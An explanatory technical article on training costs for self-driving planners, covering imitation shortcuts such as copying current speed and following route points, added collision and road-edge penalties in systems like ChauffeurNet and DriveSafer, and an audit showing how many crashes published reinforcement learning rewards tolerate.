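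Robotics researchers use the same kind of planner. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) attributes the planner's popularity to its ability to represent several different actions, and adds that the quality and coverage of the demonstrations still limit it. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) introduces DrivoR, a model that generates several candidate paths and uses a second network to score each one for safety, comfort and efficiency. DrivoR therefore chooses a path based on predicted consequences, whereas a pure flow-matching planner chooses according to how often drivers took each path.

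### Copying the current speed

A model trained with a diffusion loss can still rely on the wrong information. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while the recorder stores ten frames a second. The rule "do in the next tenth of a second what the car is doing now" is right on all 300 frames except the one where the driver moves off. A network that receives the car's speed as an input can learn this rule far more easily than it can learn to recognise traffic lights. Researchers call the result the inertia problem, because a car that has stopped tends to stay stopped.

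In moving traffic the same rule leads to late braking, which KE:SAI names as the main symptom. For example, the car might be travelling at 15 m/s when the vehicle ahead starts to brake at 3 m/s². The human driver immediately brakes at the same rate, while the model holds its speed for one second. After that second their positions differ by only 1.5 m, a modest displacement error. But if the model then brakes just as hard, it stops 15 m past the human's stopping point.

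*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning (2019)* described the general problem that a network trained by imitation can mistake something that merely accompanies the expert's actions for their cause. Its method learned policies for many possible sets of causes, then tried them out in the environment to find the right one. This worked in simplified settings built to reproduce the problem, and the paper left realistic settings to future work. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories (2020)* focused on one common case, the copycat problem, in which a network that receives past observations learns to repeat the expert's previous action. Because the misleading cue was known in advance, its method could work from recordings alone.

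For driving, developers have tried changing both the cost function and the inputs. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving (2021)* describes an earlier remedy for inertia, in which the network also had to predict the car's speed and the cost function included a separate term for that prediction. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner (2025)* cites a planner trained with the car's past positions hidden in half the examples, so that the network had to use other cues. It also cites a method that adds a penalty when information about past actions leaks into the network's decisions.

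*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation (2026)*, a paper on robot control, notes that one earlier work rejected causal confusion as the explanation and attributed the problem to the distribution shift that a model's own errors cause. Both explanations predict low error on recordings and poor driving, so that pattern doesn't show which is correct. Hiding or penalising a cue makes sense as a remedy if the model relies on the wrong one, whereas this kind of shift calls for training on the situations that the model itself gets into.

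The same paper argues that more data would not remove the shortcut in its own set-up, where part of the correct answer appears among the inputs and the network can copy it exactly. Speed in driving is a less extreme case because it predicts the next few seconds imperfectly, and copying it would produce larger errors on recordings with more braking and moving off. But ordinary traffic is mostly steady driving, so a network trained on 1,800 hours of it can still lower its training error by copying.

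### Steering towards the route points

The route points can reduce the training error even more. At the traffic island, a point on the far side shows which way the driver went. A planner that uses this point can reduce its mean squared error from 3.84 m² to zero without using the camera image. This works on most recordings because the driver followed the route. But if a point lies off the road when the model is driving, the model may still steer towards it.

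This bias also had hidden benefits. Jaeger and colleagues found that leading models in CARLA relied on it to return to their lane after drifting, since steering towards a point in the middle of the route brings the car back from either side. The models therefore looked better at correcting their own errors than their image processing would have allowed. The correction depends on the point being accurate, and a model that recovers this way has not necessarily learned where the lane is.

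KE:SAI's founding team had studied the problem before in *LEAD (2025)*, which also worked mainly in CARLA. *LEAD* found that when route information entered the network late and separately from the scene, the model overreacted to single route points and even tried to reach some that the road layout made unreachable. When the points were combined with scene information throughout the network, the model learned to keep to the road and ignore dangerous points. In garage, the points still enter only at the planner, though together with the scene tokens. The new recipe works mainly through the order of training.

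### Three stages of training

Each stage starts from the weights of the previous one. The network receives speed and route points only after it has learned something without them.

| Stage | Inputs | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Camera images | Map the surroundings from above and draw boxes around objects |
| Midtraining | Camera images and speed | Plan the human driver's path, choosing at forks from the scene alone |
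| Post-training | Camera images, speed and occasional route points | Plan the path and follow the route |

Pretraining before planning was already established. *Open X-AV* describes DiffusionLTF, a model that trained first on perception and then on difficult planning scenes, and came second in Waymo's 2025 challenge for camera-based driving. KE:SAI adds a separate stage of planning without a route. It reports that, with the same amount of computation, this worked better than supplying the route points from the start of the planner's training.

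During post-training the encoder stays frozen, so the route points can't change how it processes images. Training also drops each point with a probability of 91%. If it drops them independently, all three are missing from $0.91^3$, or about 75%, of samples, which matches the share KE:SAI reports, and all three remain in fewer than one sample in a thousand. The planner therefore has to drive from the camera images and the speed most of the time, and a route point mainly determines which branch it takes.

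The recipe restricts the speed input less. Pretraining leaves it out, but the planner receives it as soon as it starts learning to plan, and the order of the stages does not prevent the planner from copying it then. The recipe does make it easier to plan from the scene instead. By midtraining, the encoder already represents the road and the other vehicles, and the image from one second earlier lets the planner tell whether the gap to the car ahead is closing. KE:SAI lists this second image among the four elements that its experiments showed to be central, along with the diffusion loss, the three stages and the dropping of route points. The second image may have a drawback, because a pair of images also reveals the car's own motion, and the copycat problem first became known in networks that receive past observations.

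These elements address two separate faults. Averaging comes from the formula for the cost and would remain even if the network used all the right cues. Shortcuts come from the inputs. A route point that reveals the driver's choice lowers squared error, absolute error and the flow-matching loss, so replacing one of these with another doesn't remove the incentive to use it. The earlier work on speed and past actions shows that a cost function can discourage a shortcut if it includes an extra term for that cue. However, the designer has to know the cue in advance, whether to add such a term or to hide the input.

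The two changes also depend on each other. With the route points available, few forks are ambiguous and squared error does little damage. Once training hides the points, the network sees identical scenes with different answers, and squared error would teach it to aim for the island. KE:SAI's diffusion loss has to handle this ambiguity, which hiding the points created. Removing an input that predicts the driver's path can also only raise the lowest imitation cost a network can reach. KE:SAI allowed this during midtraining and got a better model at the end.

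### Results and the comparison with Alpamayo

KE:SAI reports that, on each of the six benchmarks, garage performs about as well as the best published model that, like garage, was trained only by imitation, with no further training in simulation and no tuning for the benchmark. This comparison excludes many of the strongest models.

In AlpaSim, garage also finished ahead of Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, two driving models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1 on 80,000 hours of selected driving, about 44 times as much as garage had, and published the weights but not the data or the training recipe. A small model trained on public data can therefore compete in this simulator, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the staged training or the diffusion loss put garage ahead, because the models also differ in size, design and data. The evidence for those two elements comes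 from KE:SAI's experiments on its own model, where it could change one thing at a time.

Testing on AlpaSim also favours garage. More than nine-tenths of garage's training data come from the Physical AI AV dataset, which also supplied the scenes for one track of the 2026 AlpaSim challenge. KE:SAI organised that challenge with NVIDIA and the research group OpenDriveLab, according to its *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), and garage served as the developer kit. NVIDIA had already released a newer model by the time of the comparison; PC Format's *NVIDIA udostępnia Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) reported the release in August.

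In *Lao Siji*, a different team (Gao and colleagues) compared garage with several published models on four benchmarks. These models include WA-JEPA, which builds on a network that predicts how scenes develop, and AutoVLA, which builds on a language model. HUGSIM and Odyssey, like AlpaSim, are closed-loop simulators that reconstruct real scenes. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Model | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey | NAVSIM (PDMS) |
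|---|---|---|---|---|
| garage | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 | 88.6 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 | 91.7 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 | 93.7 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 | 89.5 |

The model with the lowest NAVSIM score of the four has by far the highest scores in AlpaSim and Odyssey, and almost ties for first in HUGSIM. The table is weaker evidence for the imitation recipe itself. KE:SAI trained version 0.2 by imitation only, but Gao and colleagues say their copy of garage had also been post-trained in AlpaSim by the challenge organisers, and they gave it route points from the recorded drive.

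Their count of failures is relevant to the two shortcuts. Garage scored zero in 63 of 433 AlpaSim scenes. It left the road or the route in 29 of these, compared with 140 for DrivoR, and was at fault for hitting something ahead in 31, compared with 55 for DrivoR. Front collisions make up about half of garage's complete failures but only a quarter of DrivoR's. Copying the current speed would produce such collisions, but so would failing to see the vehicle ahead, and the count doesn't distinguish between these causes. DrivoR's share of front collisions may also be lower partly because a model that leaves the road early has less opportunity to hit the car in front.

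Whether garage or Alpamayo ranks higher also depends on the test. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored turns alone. Alpamayo 1.5 passed more of them than garage in AlpaSim, though the margin was within the statistical uncertainty, and fewer in HUGSIM and Odyssey.

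## Imitation with added penalties for collisions and leaving the road

Garage's training cost, like other pure imitation costs, contains no term for a collision. Many developers therefore keep the imitation cost and add penalties for the outcomes they want to prevent:

$$L = w_{\text{imit}}\,L_{\text{imit}} + w_{\text{safe}}\,L_{\text{safe}}$$

The ratio of the two weights sets how far the model can depart from human driving to lower the penalty.

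### ChauffeurNet's invented mistakes

An early example comes from Waymo. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a planner on 26 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving. The network receives pictures of the scene from above, with $N = 160{,}000$ pixels of 20 cm each, and predicts the car's next ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart. For each step $k$ it outputs the probability $P_k$ that the car's reference point will be at each pixel, the probability $B_k$ that the car's body will cover each pixel, a heading $\theta_k$, a fine correction to the position $\delta_k$, and a speed $s_k$. The imitation cost compares all five with the recorded values, marked with a star:

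$$L_{\text{imit}} = H(P_k, P_k^*) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} H(B_k, B_k^*) + |\theta_k - \theta_k^*| + |\delta_k - \delta_k^*| + |s_k - s_k^*|$$

Here $H$ is cross-entropy. The penalties for collisions and for leaving the road measure overlap:

$$L_{\text{collision}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} B_k\,O_k, \qquad L_{\text{road}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} B_k\,(1 - D)$$

$O_k$ is 1 on pixels that another road user occupies at that moment and 0 elsewhere, and $D$ is 1 on the road. A further term penalises straying from the line of the recorded path, and two more train the network to predict other road users' movements and the extent of the road.

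The recorded drivers did not crash, so once the network predicts paths close to theirs, the overlap with other cars is almost zero and the collision penalty has almost no effect on training. The team therefore added artificial driving mistakes to the training data. They shifted the middle of a recorded path by up to 0.5 m in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth path back to the original end point. Some of these paths hit other cars or left the road, and the team kept them so that the penalties would have an effect. Each artificial example counted a tenth as much as a real one, to keep the network from learning to swerve.

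In these examples, the imitation cost conflicts with the added penalties because it rewards copying an invented path even where the path runs into a parked car. Bansal and colleagues therefore halved the weight of the imitation cost in one version of the model. In another, they switched it off at random for half of the examples, which they call imitation dropout.

In simulation, all five versions coped with stop signs, red lights and ordinary lanes. The table shows two harder scenarios, each with 20 variations.

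| Version | Hits a parked car that it could pass | Recovers from an off-centre start before a curve |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half (sometimes stuck behind it) | None |
| With invented mistakes | About half | Half |
| With invented mistakes and penalties | About half | Half |
| The same, imitation at half weight | About half | All |
| The same, imitation dropout instead | 10% | All |

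Adding the penalties while keeping the imitation weight at 1 changed neither result, and the published formulas suggest why. A car's body covers about 240 pixels, so a plan that places it directly on top of another car adds 240/160,000, or 0.0015, to the total cost. Halving the probability of the correct position adds 0.69. Unless the code rescales these terms, the imitation cost dominates even though both weights are 1. The penalties also act on $B_k$, while the path comes from $P_k$, so they influence the path only through the parts of the network that the two outputs share.

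The last two versions have the same cost on average, because dropping a term for a random half of the examples averages out to halving its weight. The large difference in their results at the parked car must therefore come from how training progressed or from chance differences between runs.

Imitation dropout did worse in some tests. In a third scenario, the car came up behind a slower vehicle, and some versions stopped and stayed there. At the two highest approach speeds, the dropout version tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road, while the half-weight version did better. The dropout version also had a larger displacement error on 10,000 recorded examples than the version trained by imitation only, although it drove far better. It later drove a real car, but Bansal and colleagues did not consider it fully competitive with conventional motion planning.

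### A safety reward alongside imitation

ChauffeurNet's penalties apply to a path planned in a recorded scene. Four years later another Waymo team calculated them from what happened when the model drove. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, maximised the sum of a reinforcement learning reward and an imitation term:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

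The second term is the log-probability that the model $\pi$ gives to the human driver's action $a$ in situation $s$ from the recordings $D$. The reward covers only safety:

$$R = \min(d_{\text{object}} - 1,\ 0) + \text{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\ -2,\ 0)$$

Distances are in metres, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is negative while the car is on the road. Passing 0.4 m from another vehicle gives a reward of −0.6 at each time step, and driving a metre or more beyond the edge gives −2. A car that keeps at least a metre from everything receives zero, even if it is standing still. An extra network, the critic, estimates the total future reward of each action, and training shifts the model towards actions with higher estimates. The team alternated eight of these updates with one imitation update.

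The data covered more than 100,000 miles in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second training segments. The team graded scenes by difficulty using a classifier that estimates whether an existing Waymo planner would crash or nearly crash in a re-simulation. All methods did best when trained on the hardest tenth of scenes, and the table gives those results. A failure means colliding or leaving the road. "Closed-loop imitation" is MGAIL, which trains a model to match human behaviour while the model drives in the simulator.

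| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all scenes | Distance compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

On the hardest 1% of scenes, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation (in about 31 scenes out of 1,200, compared with 51). Across all scenes it failed slightly more often, but the difference was within the variation between training runs. The contrast was sharper when both methods trained on all the data. The combined method then failed about half as often on the hardest 1% (3.72% compared with 7.28%) but more often across all scenes (3.35% compared with 2.48%). This fits the team's expectation that a reward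 matters most where human examples are scarce.

The simulator may account for some of the failures in routine scenes. Other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react, so they could hit a car that drove more slowly than the original human. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. Another road user ran into the car in 15 of the combined method's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's. The combined method left the road less often (2 failures compared with 8), but it crashed after moving into the wrong lane or merging badly in 7 failures, compared with none for closed-loop imitation. The reward has no term for lanes or traffic rules.

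Later work has kept this combination. *RAD* (2025) uses reinforcement learning in photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes, with imitation as a regularising term, and reports a collision rate a third that of imitation-based methods.

### Averaging only the worst cases

A tail-weighted cost keeps the imitation error and changes how training averages it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst share of outcomes:

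$$\text{CVaR}(L) = \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid L > \nu\big]$$

The threshold $\nu$ separates the highest costs, such as the top 20%, from the rest. If a model has costs of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 5.0 on ten frames, its mean cost is 0.80 and its CVaR for the worst 20% is (1.2 + 5.0)/2 = 3.1. A second model with a cost of 0.7 on eight frames and costs of 1.0 and 2.0 on the other two has a higher mean, 0.86, but a CVaR of only 1.5. Ordinary training would select the first model, and training on CVaR would select the second.

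In this example the two worst frames each have a weight of one half instead of one tenth. In general, the weight of a rare worst case is multiplied by one over the fraction of frames in the tail. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) proves this for a planner trained against simulated adversaries. That factor may still be too small. In the invented data set of a million frames, the ten pedestrian frames needed a weight of about 16 for the safer model A to score better than model B under squared error. Training on the worst 10% multiplies their weight by only 10, so model B still scores better, with a CVaR of 0.0386 against 0.0400. For model A to score better, the tail would have to be narrower than 6.4% of the frames.

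A General Motors team applied CVaR to a driving network in *Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system*. For each batch, they calculated every frame's loss, found the 90th percentile and updated the network using only the frames above it. A single pass through the data lowered the largest errors but slightly increased errors on easy frames. On simulated highways with parked cars as obstacles, the collision rate fell from 0.83 per 100 miles to zero. The final model drove about 480 miles, and the earlier rate would have produced about four collisions over that distance, so the improvement is unlikely to be luck. But the result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 per 100 miles.

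Narrowing the tail leaves fewer samples for each update. A batch of 256 frames has about 26 in its worst 10% and two or three in its worst 1%. Suppose that frames with the costs listed above are equally common in a large data set, and each training batch contains ten drawn at random. The true CVaR for the worst 20% is 3.1, but about 35% of batches contain no frame with a cost of 5.0 and give an estimate of at most 1.2. About 26% contain two or more such frames and give an estimate of 5.0. The problem is worse for very rare events, because most batches contain none.

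Planners can also use CVaR after training. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) simulates several outcomes for each candidate plan and ranks the plans by their mean score, with deductions for poor scores in the worst share of outcomes and for large variation between outcomes.

### DriveSafer and guidance while driving

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines added training penalties with a check on the plan while driving. It builds on DiffusionDrive, a planner that refines a few typical paths in two denoising steps. A catastrophic failure here is a NAVSIM scene with a PDMS of zero, the score the benchmark gives for a collision, leaving the drivable area or driving far off the intended direction. DriveSafer reduced these failures from DiffusionDrive's 653 to 340 among 12,146 scenes, or by 48%.

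In training it adds three terms to DiffusionDrive's own cost:

$$L = L_{\text{base}} + \lambda_1\,\overline{\big(1 - M(\hat p)\big)} + \lambda_2\,\overline{\max(0,\ d_0 - d)} + \lambda_3\,\overline{\max(0,\ |j| - j_0)}$$

The bars denote averages over planned positions $\hat p$ and, in the second term, also over nearby road users. $M$ is 1 on the drivable area and 0 elsewhere, $d$ is the distance to another road user, and $j$ is the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The constants $d_0$ and $j_0$ are thresholds.

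While driving, the system generates alternatives to the planner's preferred path. It varies the heading and speed by 5%, shifts the path sideways by less than a metre, and adds the planner's second and third choices. It scores these paths against the map and the predicted movements of other road users, then chooses the safest.

Sural and Rajkumar did not test the two parts separately, but their results suggest that much of the improvement came from the guidance. Failures that involved leaving the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, while the remaining zero scores fell only from 205 to 186 and the collision score hardly changed, from 98.2 to 98.3. A check against the map can catch road departures directly. The training penalty for them is weaker than it looks, because $M$ jumps from 1 to 0 at the edge of the road and is constant elsewhere. Moving a point slightly therefore does not change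 the penalty, which gives gradient descent no direction unless the code smooths the mask. *DRIFT* (2026), which adds to another planner a constant penalty for points outside the road, acknowledges that the imitation cost has to supply the gradient that pulls those points back.

Other experiments show that guidance alone can have a large effect. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a refinement step to existing planners. When this step was added to VAD, collisions on 220 simulated routes fell from 117 to 97 even though the car drove further, and collisions per kilometre fell by 31%. In *SafeDrive*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to estimate each candidate path's risk of hitting each road user or leaving the road, and used the estimates to choose a path. Their complete system had 61 collisions in NAVSIM's 12,146 scenes. Adding the two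 detailed risk estimates to an otherwise similar system raised its collision-avoidance score from 99.2 to 99.5.

Guidance works only if the planner can produce a safe alternative. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) found that drawing new actions from the same planner avoided few collisions, because the new actions stayed close to the unsafe one. Choosing the best of several simulated candidates worked better, about as well as a model trained with reinforcement learning.

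### Learning which places are riskier

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Risk Fields for Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested a safety term that acts only in training. In their method, DRiF, the planner also produces a map of risk around the car. An added cost trains this map to rank places correctly by risk, so the method doesn't need to assign an exact number to each danger.

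For each training frame, the method samples 300 places and uses rules to assign those with a detected risk to one of three classes. The riskiest are places where the car and another road user would be at the same time. Next come places where their paths cross at different times, then places that another road user will merely occupy. Within a class, a more detailed score decides the order. For a pair of places with predicted risks $r_i$ and $r_j$, the cost is

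$$\max\big(0,\ m - y_{ij}(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if place $i$ is riskier and −1 if place $j$ is. If $m = 1$ and the network gives 0.3 to a conflict point and 0.1 to an empty lane, the cost is 0.8. It reaches zero once the two predictions differ by at least 1 in the right direction. The system does not check paths against the risk map when it drives. Any benefit comes from what the planner's shared layers have learned.

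DRiF and its baseline, TransFuser++, drove 220 routes in the Bench2Drive test, which uses the CARLA simulator. With four frames of input, DRiF completed 75.9% of the routes successfully and the baseline 69.1%. DRiF collided on 35 routes and the baseline on 50. With a single frame, DRiF collided on more routes than the baseline, 56 compared with 45. This may be because the risk classes depend on where other road users are going, which is hard to infer from one frame. Differences of 11 to 15 routes could also be partly due to chance.

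Training on the order of risks worked better than training on the rules' numerical scores. The overall driving score was 88.8 with relative risk and 85.4 with absolute scores, which is no better than the baseline's 85.7. Another ablation removed the risk task but kept the map task, and the score fell to 62.4. That comparison overstates DRiF's benefit, because the version without the risk task drove far worse than the baseline. A likely reason is that DRiF stops training on object detection and other perception tasks in its second stage, so without the risk task little remained to preserve what the network had learned about other road users.

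### Timid driving and conflicts with the human example

A car can avoid many penalties by not moving. Suppose a human driver passes between two parked cars with 0.6 m to spare on each side, and a penalty of $\lambda(1 - d)$ applies to each car at a distance $d$ of less than a metre. Steering away from one car brings the other closer, so the total penalty stays at $0.8\,\lambda$ and the only way to lower it is to stop before the gap. If the imitation cost is a squared error and stopping leaves the car 10 m behind the human's position, stopping adds 100 m² to the total cost, so driving through has the lower total until $\lambda$ exceeds 125. Without an imitation term, stopping has the lower total for any positive $\lambda$.

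The distances in Lu and colleagues' table follow this pattern. The model trained only on the safety reward covered 71% of the human distance, the combined model 88% and the model trained by imitation 98%. Adding a small reward for progress increased the distance considerably without much loss of safety, while a large one made the driving worse. The refinement step for VAD also depends on a progress term. In a smaller test without it, route completion fell by 17.6 points and mean speed from 2.43 to 1.64 m/s. Kirby and colleagues tested a safety-oriented version of DrivoR, which was safer and more comfortable but made less progress.

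Timid driving does not explain the gains of DriveSafer or DRiF. DriveSafer raised the average progress score from 82.2 to 84.4. NAVSIM gives no progress points for failed scenes. Dividing each average by the share of scenes that did not fail gives about 87 for both DriveSafer and its baseline, so the two drove about equally fast in those scenes. DRiF with four frames drove slightly faster relative to traffic than its baseline. Its added cost depends on the order of places on a map, so the planner cannot lower it by stopping.

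When the penalty and the human example favour different lateral positions, the model learns a compromise. With a parked car on one side only, a plan that leaves $x$ metres more room than the human did has a cost of $x^2 + \lambda(0.4 - x)$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The minimum is at $x = \lambda/2$, so a weight of 0.2 adds 10 cm of clearance, and any weight of 0.8 or more adds the full 40 cm. In *Enhanced Behavioral Cloning with Environmental Losses for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Fernandez Pinto and Gilles (2022) measured this trade-off on nuScenes. They surrounded each road user with a smooth penalty that rises as the planned path comes closer, and raised its weight from 0 to 10. Above a weight of 1, the plans overlapped with other road users less than the recorded human paths did, and the error against those paths began to grow.

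Moderately weighted penalties were compatible with imitating human driving. In open-loop tests in the same study, a penalty for nearing the road edge reduced overlap with areas off the road by 22% and also lowered the squared error from 1.07 to 0.98. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), also using open-loop tests, found that a safety cost alone taught a planner to tell safe paths from unsafe ones, but that the planner produced the best plans when training also included two imitation terms.

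Raising the safety weight in the training cost can slow the car without making it safer. In a racing task, *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) increased the weight from 0.1 to 10. Lap times rose from 5.136 to 5.209 seconds, but so did the number of safety violations. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) reduced violations with a learned penalty, but training was unstable because the penalty kept changing as the model learned.

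The 2026 racing study did better by alternating separate imitation and safety steps. The model drives during training and an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, so safer driving also changes the training data. The team then trained new models on this data by imitation alone. These models broke the safety limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 for models trained on data from an ordinary imitation run.

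## How many crashes a reward function tolerates

In pure reinforcement learning, the model has no human driving to imitate, so the reward function has to make driving score higher than staying parked. Most designers reward progress or speed and subtract a penalty for crashing. The size of that penalty determines how often a model can crash before staying parked would score higher. Knox and colleagues calculated this crash rate for published reward functions as part of an audit of 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving.

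The audit has eight checks. Four identify faults: unsafe reward shaping, ranking drives in the wrong order, too much tolerance of risk, and loopholes. The other four are warnings, for example that a reward omits an outcome or counts it twice. The team reconstructed ten of the rewards in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending a drive.

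### Paying for habits

In reward shaping, designers supplement the reward for the outcome with guidance on how to drive. A car that earns points only on arrival may never arrive by chance, so designers also give it points for, say, keeping to the middle of the lane. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. Some reward functions gave points for overtaking, and others penalised lane changes or any steering away from straight ahead. The behaviour they encourage often goes with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also applies when the car moves over to give an erratic pedestrian more room. None of the eight shaped rewards the team examined closely came with a separate statement of the true reward, so nobody could tell how much of the resulting behaviour was due to the shaping.

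One form of shaping avoids this problem. It gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays for the change in potential on the way to the next situation $s'$:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the destination in metres and $\gamma$ is 1. Driving 10 m closer adds 10 points and driving 10 m away subtracts 10, so a car that drives in circles gains nothing. Over a whole drive, the added terms sum to the final potential minus the initial one. If every drive ends at the same potential, this sum is the same for all drives from one starting point, and shaping can't change which drive is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this for drives of unlimited length in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A reward per metre that the car keeps after a crash does not meet the condition of equal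 final potentials, because a crash far along the route ends at a higher potential than a parked car.

### A crash halfway or a parked car

Knox and colleagues tested whether reward functions rank drives as people would. They compared a drive in which the car performs perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would prefer the crash, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the drive that crashed a higher total reward. One of those seven was for a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply. The tenth reward function could not be tested because it came from a simulation in which collisions appear to be impossible.

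The original reward for the CARLA simulator is among the seven. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points per km/h of speed gained, and deducts 2 points when the whole car is in the wrong lane. It deducts only 0.00002 points for total collision damage, the same as for losing 0.02 mm of progress. A car that crashes in the wrong lane at 60 km/h, halfway through a 1 km trip, therefore scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points. The reward in *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) fails for a different reason. It deducts points for every second below the desired speed, so a car that stays parked until time runs out scores far lower than one that crashes.

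The two rewards that passed came from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections with a blocked view and from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds.

| Reward | Parked | Crash halfway | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's original reward | 0 | 501 | 1,003 |
| Hierarchical planning | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Blocked-view intersections | −1 | −10.1 | 0.8 |
| LeTS-Drive | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |

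The totals depend on assumptions about speed, trip length and time limits. Knox and colleagues expect that other reasonable assumptions would not change the qualitative results. They print −515.71 for LeTS-Drive's crash, but the published penalty and their own later calculation both give about −2,342.

### The indifference point

A reward that ranks the three drives correctly can still set a very low standard. Suppose that a 10 km trip is worth +100 if completed, −50 if it ends in a crash halfway and 0 if not begun. Let $p$ be the share of trips that the car completes, with the rest ending in a crash. Driving and parking are equally good when

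$$p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{parked}}$$

where each $G$ is the total reward for that kind of drive. With these values, $100p - 50(1-p) = 0$, so $p$ is one third. The car then completes one trip for every two that end in a crash. It covers 10 km on the completed trip and 5 km on each of the others, which makes 20 km and two crashes, or one crash per 10 km. For a trip of length $D$, the distance per crash at the indifference point is

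$$K = D\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1}{2}\right) = D\left(\frac{G_{\text{parked}}-G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{success}}-G_{\text{parked}}}+\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

A model that drives further than $K$ between crashes scores better by driving than by parking. To set this threshold at one crash per million kilometres on the same scale, the fraction on the right must equal 99,999.5, which requires a crash value of −9,999,950.

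By this formula, the reward for blocked-view intersections scores driving and parking equally at one crash per 110 m, and LeTS-Drive's does so at one per 1.02 km. For comparison, Knox and colleagues calculated a crash rate for drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying the age group's rate of police-reported crashes by 37, an estimate of the added risk from drunk driving. LeTS-Drive's reward would still favour driving over parking for a model that crashed 2,000 times as often as these drivers. For all nine rewards, the crash rate at which driving and parking score equally was at least as high as the rate for these drivers.

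The comparison is rough because the human figures cover all kinds of roads and leave out unreported collisions, while LeTS-Drive moved at about 5 km/h through crowded intersections and bends. Its crash penalty also grows with the square of the speed. At 10 m/s, with the other values unchanged, the break-even rate would be one crash per 45 km, which is much stricter but still far short of the teenagers' roughly 2,000 km.

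Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common scale for all the outcomes of a drive, and a value of −10 million looks less extreme in those units. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. If a 10 km trip is worth $10 and a fatal crash costs $11.6 million, the indifference point is one death per 11.6 million km.

Muslimani and colleagues, who include Knox, have since turned the check into a graded measure. It runs from −1, when the reward function's ranking is the opposite of a person's, to 1, when the two are identical. In their example, a completed drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A model that crashes on one trip in ten then averages 4, which ranks it above the parked car. For someone who would rather stay parked than accept that risk, the reward function puts one of the six pairs among these four options in the wrong order and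 scores 0.67. If a crash earned +5 instead, two pairs would be in the wrong order and the score would be 0.33. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, the measure helped them pick better reward functions, but the task was a small test problem unrelated to driving.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive way to validate driving rewards other than the audit, and describes the audit's checks as hard to apply by hand. That seems fair for the search for loopholes, since a loophole can involve any behaviour, but the crash test needs only three totals.

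### Why beginners need small penalties

A reward that requires human-level safety can stop a model from learning to drive at all. With a crash value of −50, a beginner that crashes on every second trip averages +25 and keeps driving. If the crash value is −10 million, it averages about −5 million, and the quickest way to improve is to stay parked, where it learns nothing more about driving. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but note that such a model is in fact not safe enough to drive.

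The audit proposes starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to the value the designer wants as the model improves. In the 10 km example, the crash value could fall to −950 once the model crashes less than once per 100 km, and to about −100,000 once it crashes less than once per 10,000 km. The low early penalties are a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward is the true one. Training could also begin with a model that already drives reasonably well, for instance after imitation learning. The audit did not test either idea on driving and left this to later research.

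### From Roach's loophole to CaRL

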